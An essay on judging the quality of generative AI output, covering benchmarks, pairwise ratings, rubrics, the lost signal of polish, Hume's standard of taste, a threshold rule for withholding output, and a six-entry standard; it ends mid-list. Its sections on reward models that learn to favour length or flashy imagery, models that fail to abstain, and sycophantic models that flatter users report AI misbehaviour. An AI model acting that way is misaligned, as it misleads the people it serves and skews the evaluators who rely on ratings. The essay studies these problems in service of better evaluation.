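# Telling good AI outputs from impressive ones: taste and editorial judgement in evaluation

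## What makes an output good, and what only makes it look good

Evaluating generative AI means judging whether the text, pictures, programs or research it produces are any good. Developers do this to choose between versions of a model, buyers to choose a product, and editors and managers to decide what to do with an output. The properties that please people at first sight only partly overlap with those that matter once a competent person has looked closely.

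Suppose a manager asks a model whether to renew a contract with a supplier. Answer A is a five-page report with headings, a summary box, a table of risks, and sections on price, service history, alternative suppliers and the state of the market. It covers everything, but the clause that lets the supplier raise its price by 20 per cent after renewal appears in the eleventh row of a table on page four. Answer B is two sentences long: "Clause 14 lets the supplier raise its price by 20 per cent after renewal. Don't renew unless they agree to strike it out." If that clause decides the matter, B is the better answer, though someone comparing the two might understandably pick A.

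The manager here is the *recipient*, the person who has to read, use or live with an output but may not have asked for it. *Quality* is how well an output serves its purpose, as judged by someone competent who has examined it carefully. Nobody can tell whether B is good without reading clause 14 of the contract, because if that clause applies to some other product line, B is confidently wrong. *Appropriateness* is how well an output fits this recipient, purpose and occasion, including its length and what it leaves out. B's shortness is not a merit in itself, since a procurement board that must document its reasons for an auditor might rightly want something closer to A.

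*Surface features* are properties a reader notices at first reading and a writer can add without improving the content: length, formatting, confidence, ornament and praise. B also has one of these, its flat confidence. *Impressiveness* is the favourable first impression an output makes, largely through surface features and visible effort. *Taste* is the ability to tell reliably which outputs are good, including where no explicit rule settles it. *Editorial judgement* is taste applied to decisions about whether to publish, what to cut and what to send back. An editor who knew enough about contracts to understand row eleven of A would move it to the top and cut most of the rest.

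### How evaluators score outputs today

The most established method is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an answer key. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists the usual subjects as mathematics problems, science questions, commonsense puzzles and programming tasks. Most benchmarks are public, so anyone can rerun one and check the score. If the key to the contract question were "do not renew", A and B would earn the same mark as long as both reached that answer, regardless of the five pages in between. Researchers mostly report a good score on mathematics problems as if it were mathematical ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles from leading conferences, warns that where it is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading.

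Much of what managers and editors ask for has no single correct answer. With a *pairwise preference*, a judge compares two outputs for the same request and chooses one, without having to describe a perfect answer. A statistical model then turns thousands of these choices into a ranking, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. The choices can reflect tone, tact and fit, which nobody has managed to reduce to rules, but they can't reflect an error that no judge checked for. For example, a judge who hasn't seen a contract can't tell a real clause 14 from an invented one. The ranking is also only relative, so even the top output may be poor.

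Developers also use such choices to train a *reward model*, which predicts what people would prefer and whose score is then used to train another model. The data contain the choices but not the reasons for them. If judges tended to choose longer answers, the predicted score may rise with length whether those answers were more complete or only looked thorough, and training will push towards length. The blog Astral Codex Ten suggests a similar cause for the fiction of the model R1, which crams in one flashy image after another (laughter pooling on the floorboards like amber). It speculates that raters with little training rewarded such images and the model learned to repeat them.

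A *model judge* is a language model asked to score outputs or choose between them. It is cheap enough to use on millions of texts and can apply the same written instructions to each. Like a human judge, it can't check a claim about clause 14 of a contract without seeing the contract. Testers also have to find out how much polish sways each model judge.

The instructions are often a *rubric*, a list of criteria with a rule for combining the results. A rubric directs the judge to particular points and lets others see which ones an output missed. But if the criteria are price, service history, alternatives and market conditions, A gets credit for all of them and B for none. Adding sections can only raise *coverage*, the share of criteria that an output satisfies, and a list of topics gives no credit for leaving things out. Someone who already knew that clause 14 settled the question could make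 that a criterion, but they would then be exercising taste when writing the rubric, before the scoring began.

### Polish as a lost signal

For a long time, it was reasonable to judge a report by its surface. Until recently, a tidy five-page report meant that somebody had spent a day or two with the supplier's file, so the manager could infer the reading from the pages. Economists call this signalling, after the theory Michael Spence set out in 1973. The report separates careful analysts from careless ones only if the careful ones can write it with less effort. If both needed the same effort, either both would write it or neither would. Language models bring the effort close to zero for everyone.

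Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, looked for the effect in 2.1 million preprints, papers that researchers post online before or without peer review, from three large repositories. To detect AI help, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, compared the word frequencies of the originals and rewrites, and looked for later abstracts that resembled the rewrites. They measured complexity by reversing a standard readability formula, so that long sentences and long words score high. As a proxy for quality, they used whether a preprint posted since 2023 had reached a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

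Kusumegi and colleagues studied about 264,000 manuscripts and found that the writing in AI-assisted ones was more complex on average. Complex writing was associated with a better chance of publication in papers without detected AI help, but a worse chance in AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal for promotional language, and again in 7,243 submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference, where they had reviewers' scores for rejected papers as well as accepted ones.

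This is a correlation. The detector works from abstracts and misses authors who edit heavily, the people who use AI may differ from those who don't, and the data end before reasoning models arrived. Reviewers rated the more complex AI-assisted papers lower, perhaps because the science was weak, as Kusumegi and colleagues conclude, or perhaps because they disliked the style. Either way, an editor who screened AI-assisted papers from that period by how accomplished the writing sounded would have tended to favour the ones reviewers rated lower.

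*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) estimates the same loss in money. It studies Freelancer.com, where workers apply for short remote jobs with a brief written proposal and a bid. The data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024 and the 2.7 million applications they drew. A model scored each proposal on nine questions, giving 0, 1 or 2 marks for each. Five questions concern tailoring, such as whether the worker seems to have read the job post and understood the task. The other four concern relevant skills, experience, grammar and professional tone. Tailoring counts double, and a proposal that is more than 96 per cent copied from another by the same worker gets no marks for tailoring. On a small sample, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

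Before ChatGPT, on jobs that paid between $30 and $250, a proposal one standard deviation better on this scale raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. From late March 2024, an improvement of one standard deviation was worth $14.85. Scores were more spread out by then, so the value of each point on the 18-point scale fell more steeply, from about $9.20 to about $3.30 based on the study's coefficients.

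The click records suggest why. In the earlier period, applications that workers spent longer on scored higher, even among applications from the same worker. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, those that workers spent longer on scored lower. The scores also stopped predicting whether a hired worker would complete the job successfully.

Before ChatGPT, employers paid for tailoring in cover letters, but the amount they would pay for the other four criteria, including grammar and tone, was statistically indistinguishable from zero. This complicates the idea that polish carried the information. It makes sense, since a freelancer can perfect one letter and paste it fifty times. Tailoring was valuable as evidence that somebody had read the particular job post, and a model can now produce that evidence too. *Labor market signals* (2026) similarly reports that AI improved cover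 letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but that the gains brought no extra interviews because they were mostly in the standardised passages, which recruiters cared less about.

How much harm follows is less certain. Galdin and Silbert used data from before ChatGPT to simulate a market in which proposals carry no information. They estimate that workers in the top fifth for ability would be hired 19 per cent less often, and those in the bottom fifth 14 per cent more often. The actual market of 2024 was less extreme, as a better proposal kept more than half its old value. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), which uses data from the same platform, also concludes that cover letters became less informative, but finds no evidence that overall matching rates or wages changed. The two studies can both be right, because those totals could hold steady while the wrong people got the jobs.

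The old signal was also unfair. In the preprint data, the largest increases in output after authors took up AI, as high as 89 per cent in one repository, came from researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, which suggests that having to write in English had been holding them back. The law professor John McGinnis argues that unaided labour is only a means in scholarship, and that what counts is whether the work improves understanding. Sag, in *The unwritten and the unread* (2026), finds this reasonable but incomplete. He read some 60 to 80 submissions to two academic roundtables in a year and reports that it used to be easier to spot an author who had not read the literature. He says readers who can't tell real thought from simulated thought will tend to discount both. The analyst who did spend two days on the supplier's file then loses credit too.

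Dictionaries define *slop* as a type of content. MINT Lab's *AI Slop* reports Merriam-Webster's definition as low-quality digital content, usually produced in quantity by AI. A definition better suited to this section would be fluent generated material with little worth to its recipient. In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers, Duede and colleagues (2026) doubt that any definition will cleanly separate slop from other material, and they list features that typical cases share, including surface competence with little substance beneath it.

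So and Long (2026), in *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop*, use "slop" differently. According to a summary in Fabio Giglietto's online research notes, they use it to describe a condition in which generated content has become so common, and so competent on the surface, that the signs people once used to judge quality and credibility no longer work reliably. The worth of any one item depends on who made it, who uses it and why. A filter for machine-written text therefore tests for the wrong thing, and it is also inaccurate, with work they cite finding average false-positive rates above 60 per cent for non-native writers of English.

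Under the dictionary's definition, the manager would ask whether Answer A is slop. On So and Long's view, her problem is that A would look much the same whether or not it was based on a careful reading of the contract, and she would have that problem even if A were excellent. Their article offers a framework but no new data. The Freelancer.com figures support a weaker version of their view, in which the signs lose much of their value without becoming useless. So and Long recommend that institutions invest in judgement itself, which assumes that some people have better judgement than others.

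### Whether taste can be right or wrong

In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the philosopher David Hume argues that nobody believes all tastes are equally right when two works differ greatly in quality. The opposing view is that beauty is a feeling in the person who looks, and since a feeling refers to nothing beyond itself, every feeling is as right as any other. But anyone who ranked the forgotten poet John Ogilby as Milton's equal would seem to Hume as absurd as someone who thought a molehill as high as Tenerife.

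Hume's solution starts from the observation that some works have pleased people across very different countries and centuries. He infers that human beings are built to respond to certain qualities, and that when someone doesn't respond, there is usually an obstacle. The reader may lack practice, have nothing to compare the work with, or hold a grudge against the author. Good critics are free of these obstacles. They have strong sense, a delicate perception of small ingredients, practice, a wide range of comparison and freedom from prejudice, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste. This standard gives a reason to trust one person's response over another's, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* stresses that it does not turn feelings into true or false statements.

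Some 270 years ago, Hume made several remarks that apply to A and B. He wants a critic to go through a work more than once, because thought is hurried on the first reading and because florid, superficial beauty, the kind that makes a work merely impressive, pleases at first but soon palls. He also holds that every work has a purpose and is better or worse as it serves it, and that a critic of a speech must judge it from the position of its intended audience. Some disagreement remains, and Hume calls it blameless. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong at any age. *The Chief Business of the True Judges in Hume's Standard of Taste* (2024) goes further and reads the joint verdict as including such differences, so that good critics need not converge at all. On that reading, a split panel does not prove that any of its members judged badly.

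The standard objection is that the account is circular, because it defines good works as those that good critics approve and good critics as those who approve good works. Windsor (2023), in *Not Circular*, traces the best-known version of this objection to the philosopher Peter Kivy. To avoid the circularity, Kivy proposed that we can recognise good sense and lack of prejudice without knowing anything about art. He also thought we could infer delicacy of taste from a person's general emotional sensitivity. Windsor accepts the first claim but finds little support for the second, since a person may be deeply affected by life's misfortunes and still fail to notice what is in a painting.

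Windsor's own reply uses a story that Hume borrows from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste wine from a barrel and call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The company laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. Windsor argues that general rules can confirm a critic's judgement of art as the key confirmed the tasters' judgement of the wine. People draw these rules from works that have lasted, and works last by wide consent over generations, which requires no panel of certified critics. In a dispute, one critic can point to a flaw that the other missed and appeal to a rule that both accept. This removes the logical circularity, but the test is still rough in practice. Rules have exceptions, and Windsor concedes that Caravaggio was out of favour from the mid-seventeenth century until the early twentieth.

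Another doubt is whether anyone should defer to good critics, even if we can find them. Astral Codex Ten accepts that bad taste is real, and describes it as the overuse of cheap tricks that wow an untrained audience. But it also suggests that connoisseurs may get no more pleasure from their refined art than the author's small daughter gets from "Choo Choo Train". This is a serious objection when pleasure is the whole purpose, and the untrained recipient may then be the right judge. It is much weaker for the supplier contract, because the manager did not ask for a pleasant read, and if she renews after reading A, the price goes up by a fifth however much she enjoyed it.

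Her case also doesn't have to wait for posterity, because someone can check clause 14 of the contract. A judge who had already picked out that clause from the full file has passed the same test as the men with the wine. A short story has no comparable clause to check, so an evaluator has to rely more on practised readers and their record of noticing flaws that others agree are there once they see them.

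## Deciding whether there should be an output at all

The manager with the supplier contract may not need a report. If she has already read clause 14, she would spend time reading either answer and learn nothing new, yet a judge comparing A with B still has to choose one.

Nearly every benchmark fails to credit a model for withholding an output when it should. Answer keys normally score both a blank and a wrong answer as zero, so a model can only gain by guessing. Pairwise comparisons pick one of two outputs as the winner. Some testers let judges mark both as bad, but that verdict doesn't record whether the recipient would have been better off with nothing. Coverage rubrics give an empty page zero. Developers who choose between model versions by these scores will tend to keep the ones that answer more often and at greater length.

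### Putting "no output" among the candidates

An evaluator can test whether an output was needed by including "no output" as a candidate, meaning an empty reply to a question or the unchanged original text for an edit. If the output is long, the evaluator should also include a one-line version. The judge then decides whether the recipient would be better off with the output than with the alternative, counting the time it takes to read. The test set has to include some requests that need no output, such as "improve this email" when the email is already fine, because otherwise the "no output" candidate will lose every time.

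Including the empty candidate in a ranking also shows which models do better than doing nothing. A model might edit better than all the others and still lose to the unchanged text in most comparisons, but a ranking without the empty candidate would show only that it came first.

How sure should anyone be that an output will help before delivering it? Suppose it helps with probability p. Helping is worth b to the recipient and failing to help costs c, both measured against receiving nothing. On average, delivering the output is worth pb − (1 − p)c, and withholding it is worth zero. Delivering is therefore better when pb is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

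p > c/(b + c).

If b is 3 and c is 1, the threshold is 1/4. It can then make sense to deliver an output that will probably be useless, because one success makes up for three failures. If the output is advice that would do nine times as much harm when wrong as good when right, the threshold is 9/10. Only the ratio of b to c matters, so nobody has to estimate either one separately.

The same values can be used to score a test. Suppose two models receive the same 100 requests. The first answers them all and helps 60 times, so it scores 60 × 3 − 40 × 1 = 140. The second withholds 30 answers, helps with 56 of the remaining 70 and fails with 14, so it scores 56 × 3 − 14 × 1 = 154. A benchmark that counted only successes would put the first model ahead, 60 to 56. A model that never answered would score zero, so it could beat only models that scored below zero.

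In the supplier example, people spend the reading time whether or not the report helps them, so b has to be the time saved minus the reading time. Suppose Answer A takes 12 minutes to read, somebody sends it to ten people, and it saves each person who needs it 48 minutes in the contract file. The ten spend two hours reading it in total. Then b is 36 minutes, c is 12, and the threshold is again a quarter. If three of the ten need the report, the group gains 3 × 36 − 7 × 12 = 24 minutes. If two need it, the group loses 24 minutes, and if only the manager does, it loses 72.

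Answer B takes half a minute to read. If it saves her the same 48 minutes, the threshold drops to about 1 per cent, and sending it to all ten people saves a net 43 minutes even if she is the only one who needed it.

Avoiding a 20 per cent price rise could easily be worth more than two hours of office time, which is a reason to tell the manager but not to copy in the other nine. A sender who can tell the readers apart should apply the rule to each of them separately.

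### Training a model to hold back

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has applied this reasoning to more than 400 million requests a day. Whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, its Tab model tries to predict the next edit, and the programmer can accept the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. In the company's 2025 account, *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain that wrong suggestions distract people, and that sometimes even a perfect model couldn't know what the programmer will do next. In those situations, they want the model to show nothing.

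One way to decide whether to show an output is to put a filter after the model. In 2022, Parth Thakkar found that GitHub Copilot calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15 per cent, Copilot showed nothing. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score estimated the chance of acceptance. If so, the cut-off would suit a programmer who gains nearly six times as much from a good suggestion as they lose from a bad one.

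Cursor trained the Tab model itself to withhold suggestions that users would probably reject. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries varied actions and training makes those that earned a high reward more likely. In the simplified version that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. These are the values 3 and 1 from above divided by four. The expected reward for a suggestion is therefore positive only if its chance of acceptance is above 25 per cent. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code. The method needs users' reactions to the current version of the model, so Cursor kept releasing new versions, and each round took one and a half to two hours.

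The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before for the same amount of programming, but rejected fewer. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30 of them, the new one would show 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. The 30 is an invented figure, because Cursor published only the relative changes.

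That is a good result for the people being interrupted, though it comes from the company that sells the editor. Pressing Tab also shows only that a suggestion looked right to the programmer at that moment, and they may delete the code an hour later.

Chat models face a similar decision when a question has no definite answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that cover several reasons for not answering, including questions with no known answer, missing details, false premises, dependence on personal interpretation and out-of-date information. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Fine-tuning for reasoning, which trains a model to work through a problem in steps, reduced abstention by 24 per cent on average. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers explicitly train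 such models. One plausible cause is that this training rewards a correct final answer but doesn't reward saying that there isn't one.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a follow-up from later in 2025, partly supports that explanation. It reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but don't abstain when it isn't, and it proposes a method for improving this. If this is right, the models' failure to abstain came more from lacking a reason to do so than from an inability to recognize unsolvable problems. Both papers predate the models of late 2026, so their figures are a poor guide to current systems, but anyone can run the benchmark again.

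Abstaining here means declining to give a definite answer, so the best reply may still be an output, such as a one-line question about the missing detail. The benchmark also can't cover the manager who has already read clause 14. Her question has an answer, and the model may get it right, but she doesn't need it. To detect that, an evaluator must know something about the recipient as well as the question.

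### What unwanted output costs its recipients

The person who sends an output seldom bears c. When writing took days, the effort at least discouraged people from sending reports nobody needed. In *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) gave the name “workslop” to AI-generated work that office workers now receive, which looks good but lacks substance. Gizmodo quotes their main complaint, that workslop shifts effort from the creator to the receiver.

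The article draws on an online survey of US desk workers that BetterUp, a coaching company, ran with Stanford's Social Media Lab in August and September 2025. According to BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, 40 per cent had received workslop in the previous month, and each incident took about two hours to resolve. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. These figures agree only if the $186 applies just to the 40 per cent who received workslop, since applying it to all 10,000 employees would give about $22 million a year. Fortune (2025) reports that about half of those surveyed thought colleagues who sent workslop were less creative, capable or reliable.

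These numbers are weak. People reported what they believed they had received and estimated the time themselves. BetterUp gives the sample as 1,150 people on one page and 1,004 on another, and it sells a service that it presents as the remedy. The figures also don't account for the time that useful AI work saved or for the bad memos that colleagues used to write by hand. The survey is decent evidence that many office workers recognise the complaint, but I would not use its two hours as c in the threshold rule.

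The records of curl, a free program that transfers data over the internet, are better evidence, because its developers check whether each security report is right. From April 2019, curl paid a bounty to people who reported security flaws. The scheme led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* that the scheme would stop on 31 January 2026. The share of reports that turned out to be real vulnerabilities had fallen from more than 15 per cent in earlier years to less than 5 per cent from the start of 2025.

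Each report took three or four members of curl's seven-person security team perhaps half an hour each, and sometimes as long as three hours. If three and a half people spend half an hour each, one report takes 1.75 person-hours. When 15 per cent of reports are real, the team spends about 12 person-hours for every vulnerability it confirms, and at 5 per cent it spends 35. By the threshold rule, reading every report is worthwhile at 15 per cent if the benefit of reading a real one is at least about six times the harm of reading a false one. At 5 per cent, the benefit has to be at least 19 times the harm.

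A flaw in widely used software may well be worth that, and Stenberg kept reading reports. He removed the money because he suspected it attracted people who had nothing to lose by sending a bad one. Other open-source projects that paid bounties, including Ruby, Node and Rails, saw no rise in reports comparable to curl's, and Stenberg says the exact reason is still unclear.

arXiv, the largest preprint server, tried a limit on quantity. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports 40,363 submissions in September 2026, against 20,569 two years earlier. They generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. From 1 October, arXiv allowed each submitter two new papers a month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Submissions rose anyway. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to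 preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) gives the October total as 42,152, a record and about 4 per cent more than in September.

One month can't show whether the cap works, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without it. The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blog, predicts that large collaborations will get around it by taking turns submitting. Most researchers also don't write three papers a month, so the cap doesn't stop them from submitting a poor one.

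Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle, arguing that arXiv has tied the amount of science entering the record to how much time its moderators have, when it should depend on how much science people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. In the terms of the threshold rule, a cap does not depend on p or b for any particular paper. Its best feature is that an author with five manuscripts and two places has to decide which ones are worth a reader's time, and the author is often the person best able to tell.

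### Worth depends on what already exists

The benefit b is the gain over what the recipient already has, so it shrinks as good alternatives accumulate. Suppose an output would be worth 3 to someone with nothing, but this recipient already has a version worth 2. The new one adds only 1, so with c still at 1, the threshold rises from a quarter to a half.

This matters for generated text because so much of it is alike. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang and colleagues collected about 26,000 real requests that have many acceptable answers, and looked for repetition within each language model and similarity between models. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, most of the answers described time as a river or, less often, a weaver. They had set the models to choose words with a good deal of randomness, which is the usual remedy for repetition, but it had not done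 much.

A judge who sees only one of those metaphors may reasonably call it good, while one who has read forty knows that another river metaphor adds very little. A pairwise preference between two outputs doesn't reveal this repetition, but an evaluator can add a sample of existing answers to the comparison and ask what the new one contributes. Switching to another company's model may not help much, given how similar the models were to one another. Sameness isn't always a fault, since ten models that all report clause 14 correctly should agree.

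Mathematicians had a sharper version of this argument in September 2026, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion that carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. About a week later, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields Medal winners, including himself, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, when solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

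The medallists describe a change in mathematics similar to what happened to the tidy report. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign that somebody had found new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the proof, until a student could learn it from a textbook. AI solutions, they say, often come out in a rush, without a proper write-up, a clear account of the new methods or credit to earlier work, so even a correct proof no longer guarantees that anyone understands more than before.

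Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, adds that results and understanding are hard to separate even for people who only want to use the results. Without some understanding, an outsider won't know what to ask to get the answer she needs.

An unsolved problem may also have value as something to learn from. If leaving it alone is worth w, the rule becomes p > (c + w)/(b + c), and with b at 3 and both c and w at 1, the threshold is a half. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about 11. He failed, but he discovered patterns in the differences between powers that later helped him understand polynomials. However, he was working on the case of cubes, which Euler had solved more than two hundred years before. He learned from it because he didn't know the solution, so publishing a proof may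 reduce w less than the argument suggests.

Gowers agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of aims. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, and others the reverse. He doesn't want to tell a large part of the profession, himself included, that its temperament is wrong. He discloses that OpenAI has given him free, early access to its models but has never paid him.

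Others defend the results more strongly. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), the Oxford mathematician András Juhász imagines cancer researchers who turn down a quick cure from AI because they value the experience of running experiments. He argues that if the open problems matter to the public, keeping AI away from them does harm, and if they don't, it is hard to say why anyone should pay for the work. He adds that people can study a readable proof, whoever found it. This is a strong argument against some mathematicians' proposal to reserve problems for humans. It has less force against the declaration, which doesn't ask for a ban and says that AI could speed up real understanding.

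In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind calls understanding partly a luxury. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood, and he thinks they can build on machine-checked proofs in the same way. The other respondent, M. Levent Doğan, accepts that understanding is the purpose but thinks the complaint comes late, because universities have counted papers for decades. He finds it strange to reward output for so long and then blame machines for producing it efficiently.

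Much of this disagreement is about who the proof is for. A computer-checked proof is enough for an engineer who needs to know whether a statement is true. A graduate student needs the idea behind it, so a correct proof that nobody can follow does little for him. Counting solved problems measures the benefit to the engineer. To measure the benefit to the student, an evaluator could test whether readers of a proof can use its method on something else. Neither side offers that kind of data.

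### The case for letting more through

One objection to this caution is that people can throw away what they don't want, and Stenberg's experience with curl's bug bounty gives it some support. From 2019 until late 2024, curl received 477 reports, and 65.3 per cent of them were neither security problems nor other bugs. He still called the bounty a great success, because the team could dismiss most of the bad reports in a few minutes. The worse a report was, the faster they could usually reject it.

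The trouble came from bad reports that looked good. A long, well-presented argument for a flaw that doesn't exist can take hours to disprove, and Stenberg warned that enough of them could stop the team from doing anything else. Filtering therefore takes the least effort when output is obviously bad, and AI has made convincing bad output easier to produce. Filtering can also take people little time when a machine does the checking. Curl runs about 200 automated jobs on proposed changes to its code, and people needn't spend time on a change until it passes, but no such test exists for a five-page memo about a supplier.

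A second objection is that restraint may hurt the wrong people. Researchers who find it hard to write in English appear to have gained a lot from AI, as the preprint data showed, and a reader who distrusts every fluent page will dismiss their findings along with the slop. The threshold rule doesn't require that, since its test is whether the output helps, regardless of who or what wrote it. arXiv's cap probably doesn't hurt slow writers much either, as few of them would submit three papers in a month. Blanket suspicion of machine-assisted prose is a greater danger to them, and it would also exclude Avasthi's own post. She dictated her grievances to the model Claude, had it organise them, and then revised the draft wherever she disagreed.

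People produce slop too, and Stenberg complains of "human slop" as well as the AI kind. For the team that has to read a worthless report, it makes no difference who wrote it. But the share of reports that identified real vulnerabilities fell by about two-thirds, and a person without AI can write only so many convincing false reports in a week. Human slop is no excuse for AI slop, but it means a ban on AI would still have left curl with plenty of reports to reject.

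The most serious objection is that nobody sees the outputs the model withholds. Recipients complain about useless reports and intrusive suggestions, but they can't complain about a helpful output that never arrived. A developer who responds only to complaints will keep raising the threshold, and each increase will look like an improvement in the records because the remaining outputs have a higher success rate. The developer can check for this by delivering a small random sample of the outputs that the model would have withheld. With b at 3 and c at 1, if clearly more than a quarter of them help, the model is withholding too much.

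## Stating what would serve the person who receives it

The threshold rule counts how often an output helps, so it works only if someone has defined what helping means. An evaluator should write that definition down before reading any output. Someone who reads Answer A before doing so will notice its sections on service history and alternative suppliers, and may then mark Answer B down for lacking them, even though the manager never asked for them.

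### A standard in six entries

The evaluator starts with the recipient, what they will decide or do with the output, and what they already know. From these it is usually possible to work out what the output must contain and what it should leave out. The last entry is one condition that sinks the output whatever else it contains. After a short talk with the manager, and without having read the contract, an evaluator might write this:

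| Entry | Supplier contract |
|---|---|
| Recipient | The manager who signs the renewal; no legal training, about five minutes |
| Decision | Renew, refuse or renegotiate |
| Already knows | The current price, and that the service has been good |
| Must be there | A recommendation and any term that could change it, with the clause number, in the first few lines |
| Leave out | Anything that would not affect her decision, including the service history |
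| Sinks it | It misstates what the contract allows either side to do |

Answer A contains the decisive term, but on page four, where a reader with five minutes will probably miss it. Most of its other pages belong under "leave out". Answer B satisfies every entry if it is right about clause 14. If it is wrong, it fails the last entry, which is enough to reject it no matter how well its length suits her.

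The entry on required content covers any term that could change the recommendation and doesn't mention clause 14, so an evaluator can use the same wording for a hundred contracts that nobody has read yet.

For the procurement board and its auditor, much of A, such as the section on alternative suppliers, moves from "leave out" to "must be there", and B fails. This reverses the ranking of the two answers, so a verdict such as "B is better" means little unless the evaluator names the recipient.

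People tend to neglect the "leave out" entry because it is easier to think of things a report could include. One way to fill it is to ask of each proposed item what the manager would do differently without it. If the answer is nothing, the item goes under "leave out". There should be only one sinking condition, and a judge should be able to check it against a document or a fact. With five, nearly every output sinks and the judges start making exceptions.

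Sometimes an output contains something valuable that the standard doesn't cover, such as the news that the supplier is about to be sold. The evaluator can add it to the standard, but should then reread all the outputs against the new version. Otherwise the evaluator has in effect written a rule that favours the output that made the best impression.

### Liking an answer and being served by it

The judge is the best authority on "Which do you like better?" because it is about the judge's own reaction, but whether the manager can now make a sound decision about the contract depends on the manager and the contract. The two answers often agree, since most people dislike being misled once they find out. They differ when an output pleases its reader in a way that the reader can't check or would rather not check.

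Personal advice is a good test of whether an output serves the person who receives it, because the person asking usually hopes to hear that they were right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 people in the United States, on the effects of *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or praising the user beyond what the facts support.

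In two of the experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all four, the forum's users had judged that the original poster was in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum, then wrote a message to the other person in the dispute. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

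Participants who got the flattering version felt more in the right, by 2.04 and 1.53 points on a seven-point scale in the imagined disputes and by 1.04 points in the live chat. They were also 28 and 21 per cent less willing to apologise, take the initiative or change their own behaviour in the imagined disputes, and 10 per cent less willing in the live chat. In an exploratory analysis of the messages, 75 per cent of those who read the disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who read the flattering one.

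Yet they rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and were about 13 per cent more likely to say they would return with similar questions. Participants often described the flattering model as "objective" or "honest", so asking them whether it was fair would not have exposed the problem. Rewriting the replies in a neutral, machine-like tone did not significantly change how much they swayed people. Participants rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI, but it swayed them just as much.

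The live chat is closer to real use than the imagined disputes, but it is harder to interpret because nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some participants may have owed no apology. In all three experiments, Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and left out a neutral condition, because readers often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore don't show how flattery compares with a balanced answer. Participants also reported what they intended to do, which may not match what they did.

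The imagined disputes are enough to show that ratings can mislead an evaluator. In those disputes, outside opinion was that the person had behaved badly, and the person gave a higher rating to the reply that made them less willing to put it right. An evaluator who collected only the ratings would have picked that reply. People also reward flattery when they vote between models, though measuring how much takes a separate method.

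Suppose someone wants to know whether to apologise to a friend. They already know their own side of the story, so a standard written in advance would require the reply to cover how the friend may have seen it. Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering replies were significantly less likely to mention the other person's perspective. A judge can check whether a reply mentions it without having a view on who was right.

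### What three copy-editors agreed on

The entries still have to mean the same thing to different judges. The nearest evidence comes from an attempt to measure slop. Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 people who worked in fields such as writing, journalism, linguistics and philosophy what makes a text slop. They sorted the answers into three themes:

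- information utility, which covers density (how much substance there is for the length) and relevance
- information quality, which covers factual errors and bias
- style quality, which covers repetition and stock structure, coherence, and tone, with wordiness and needlessly difficult vocabulary counted under tone

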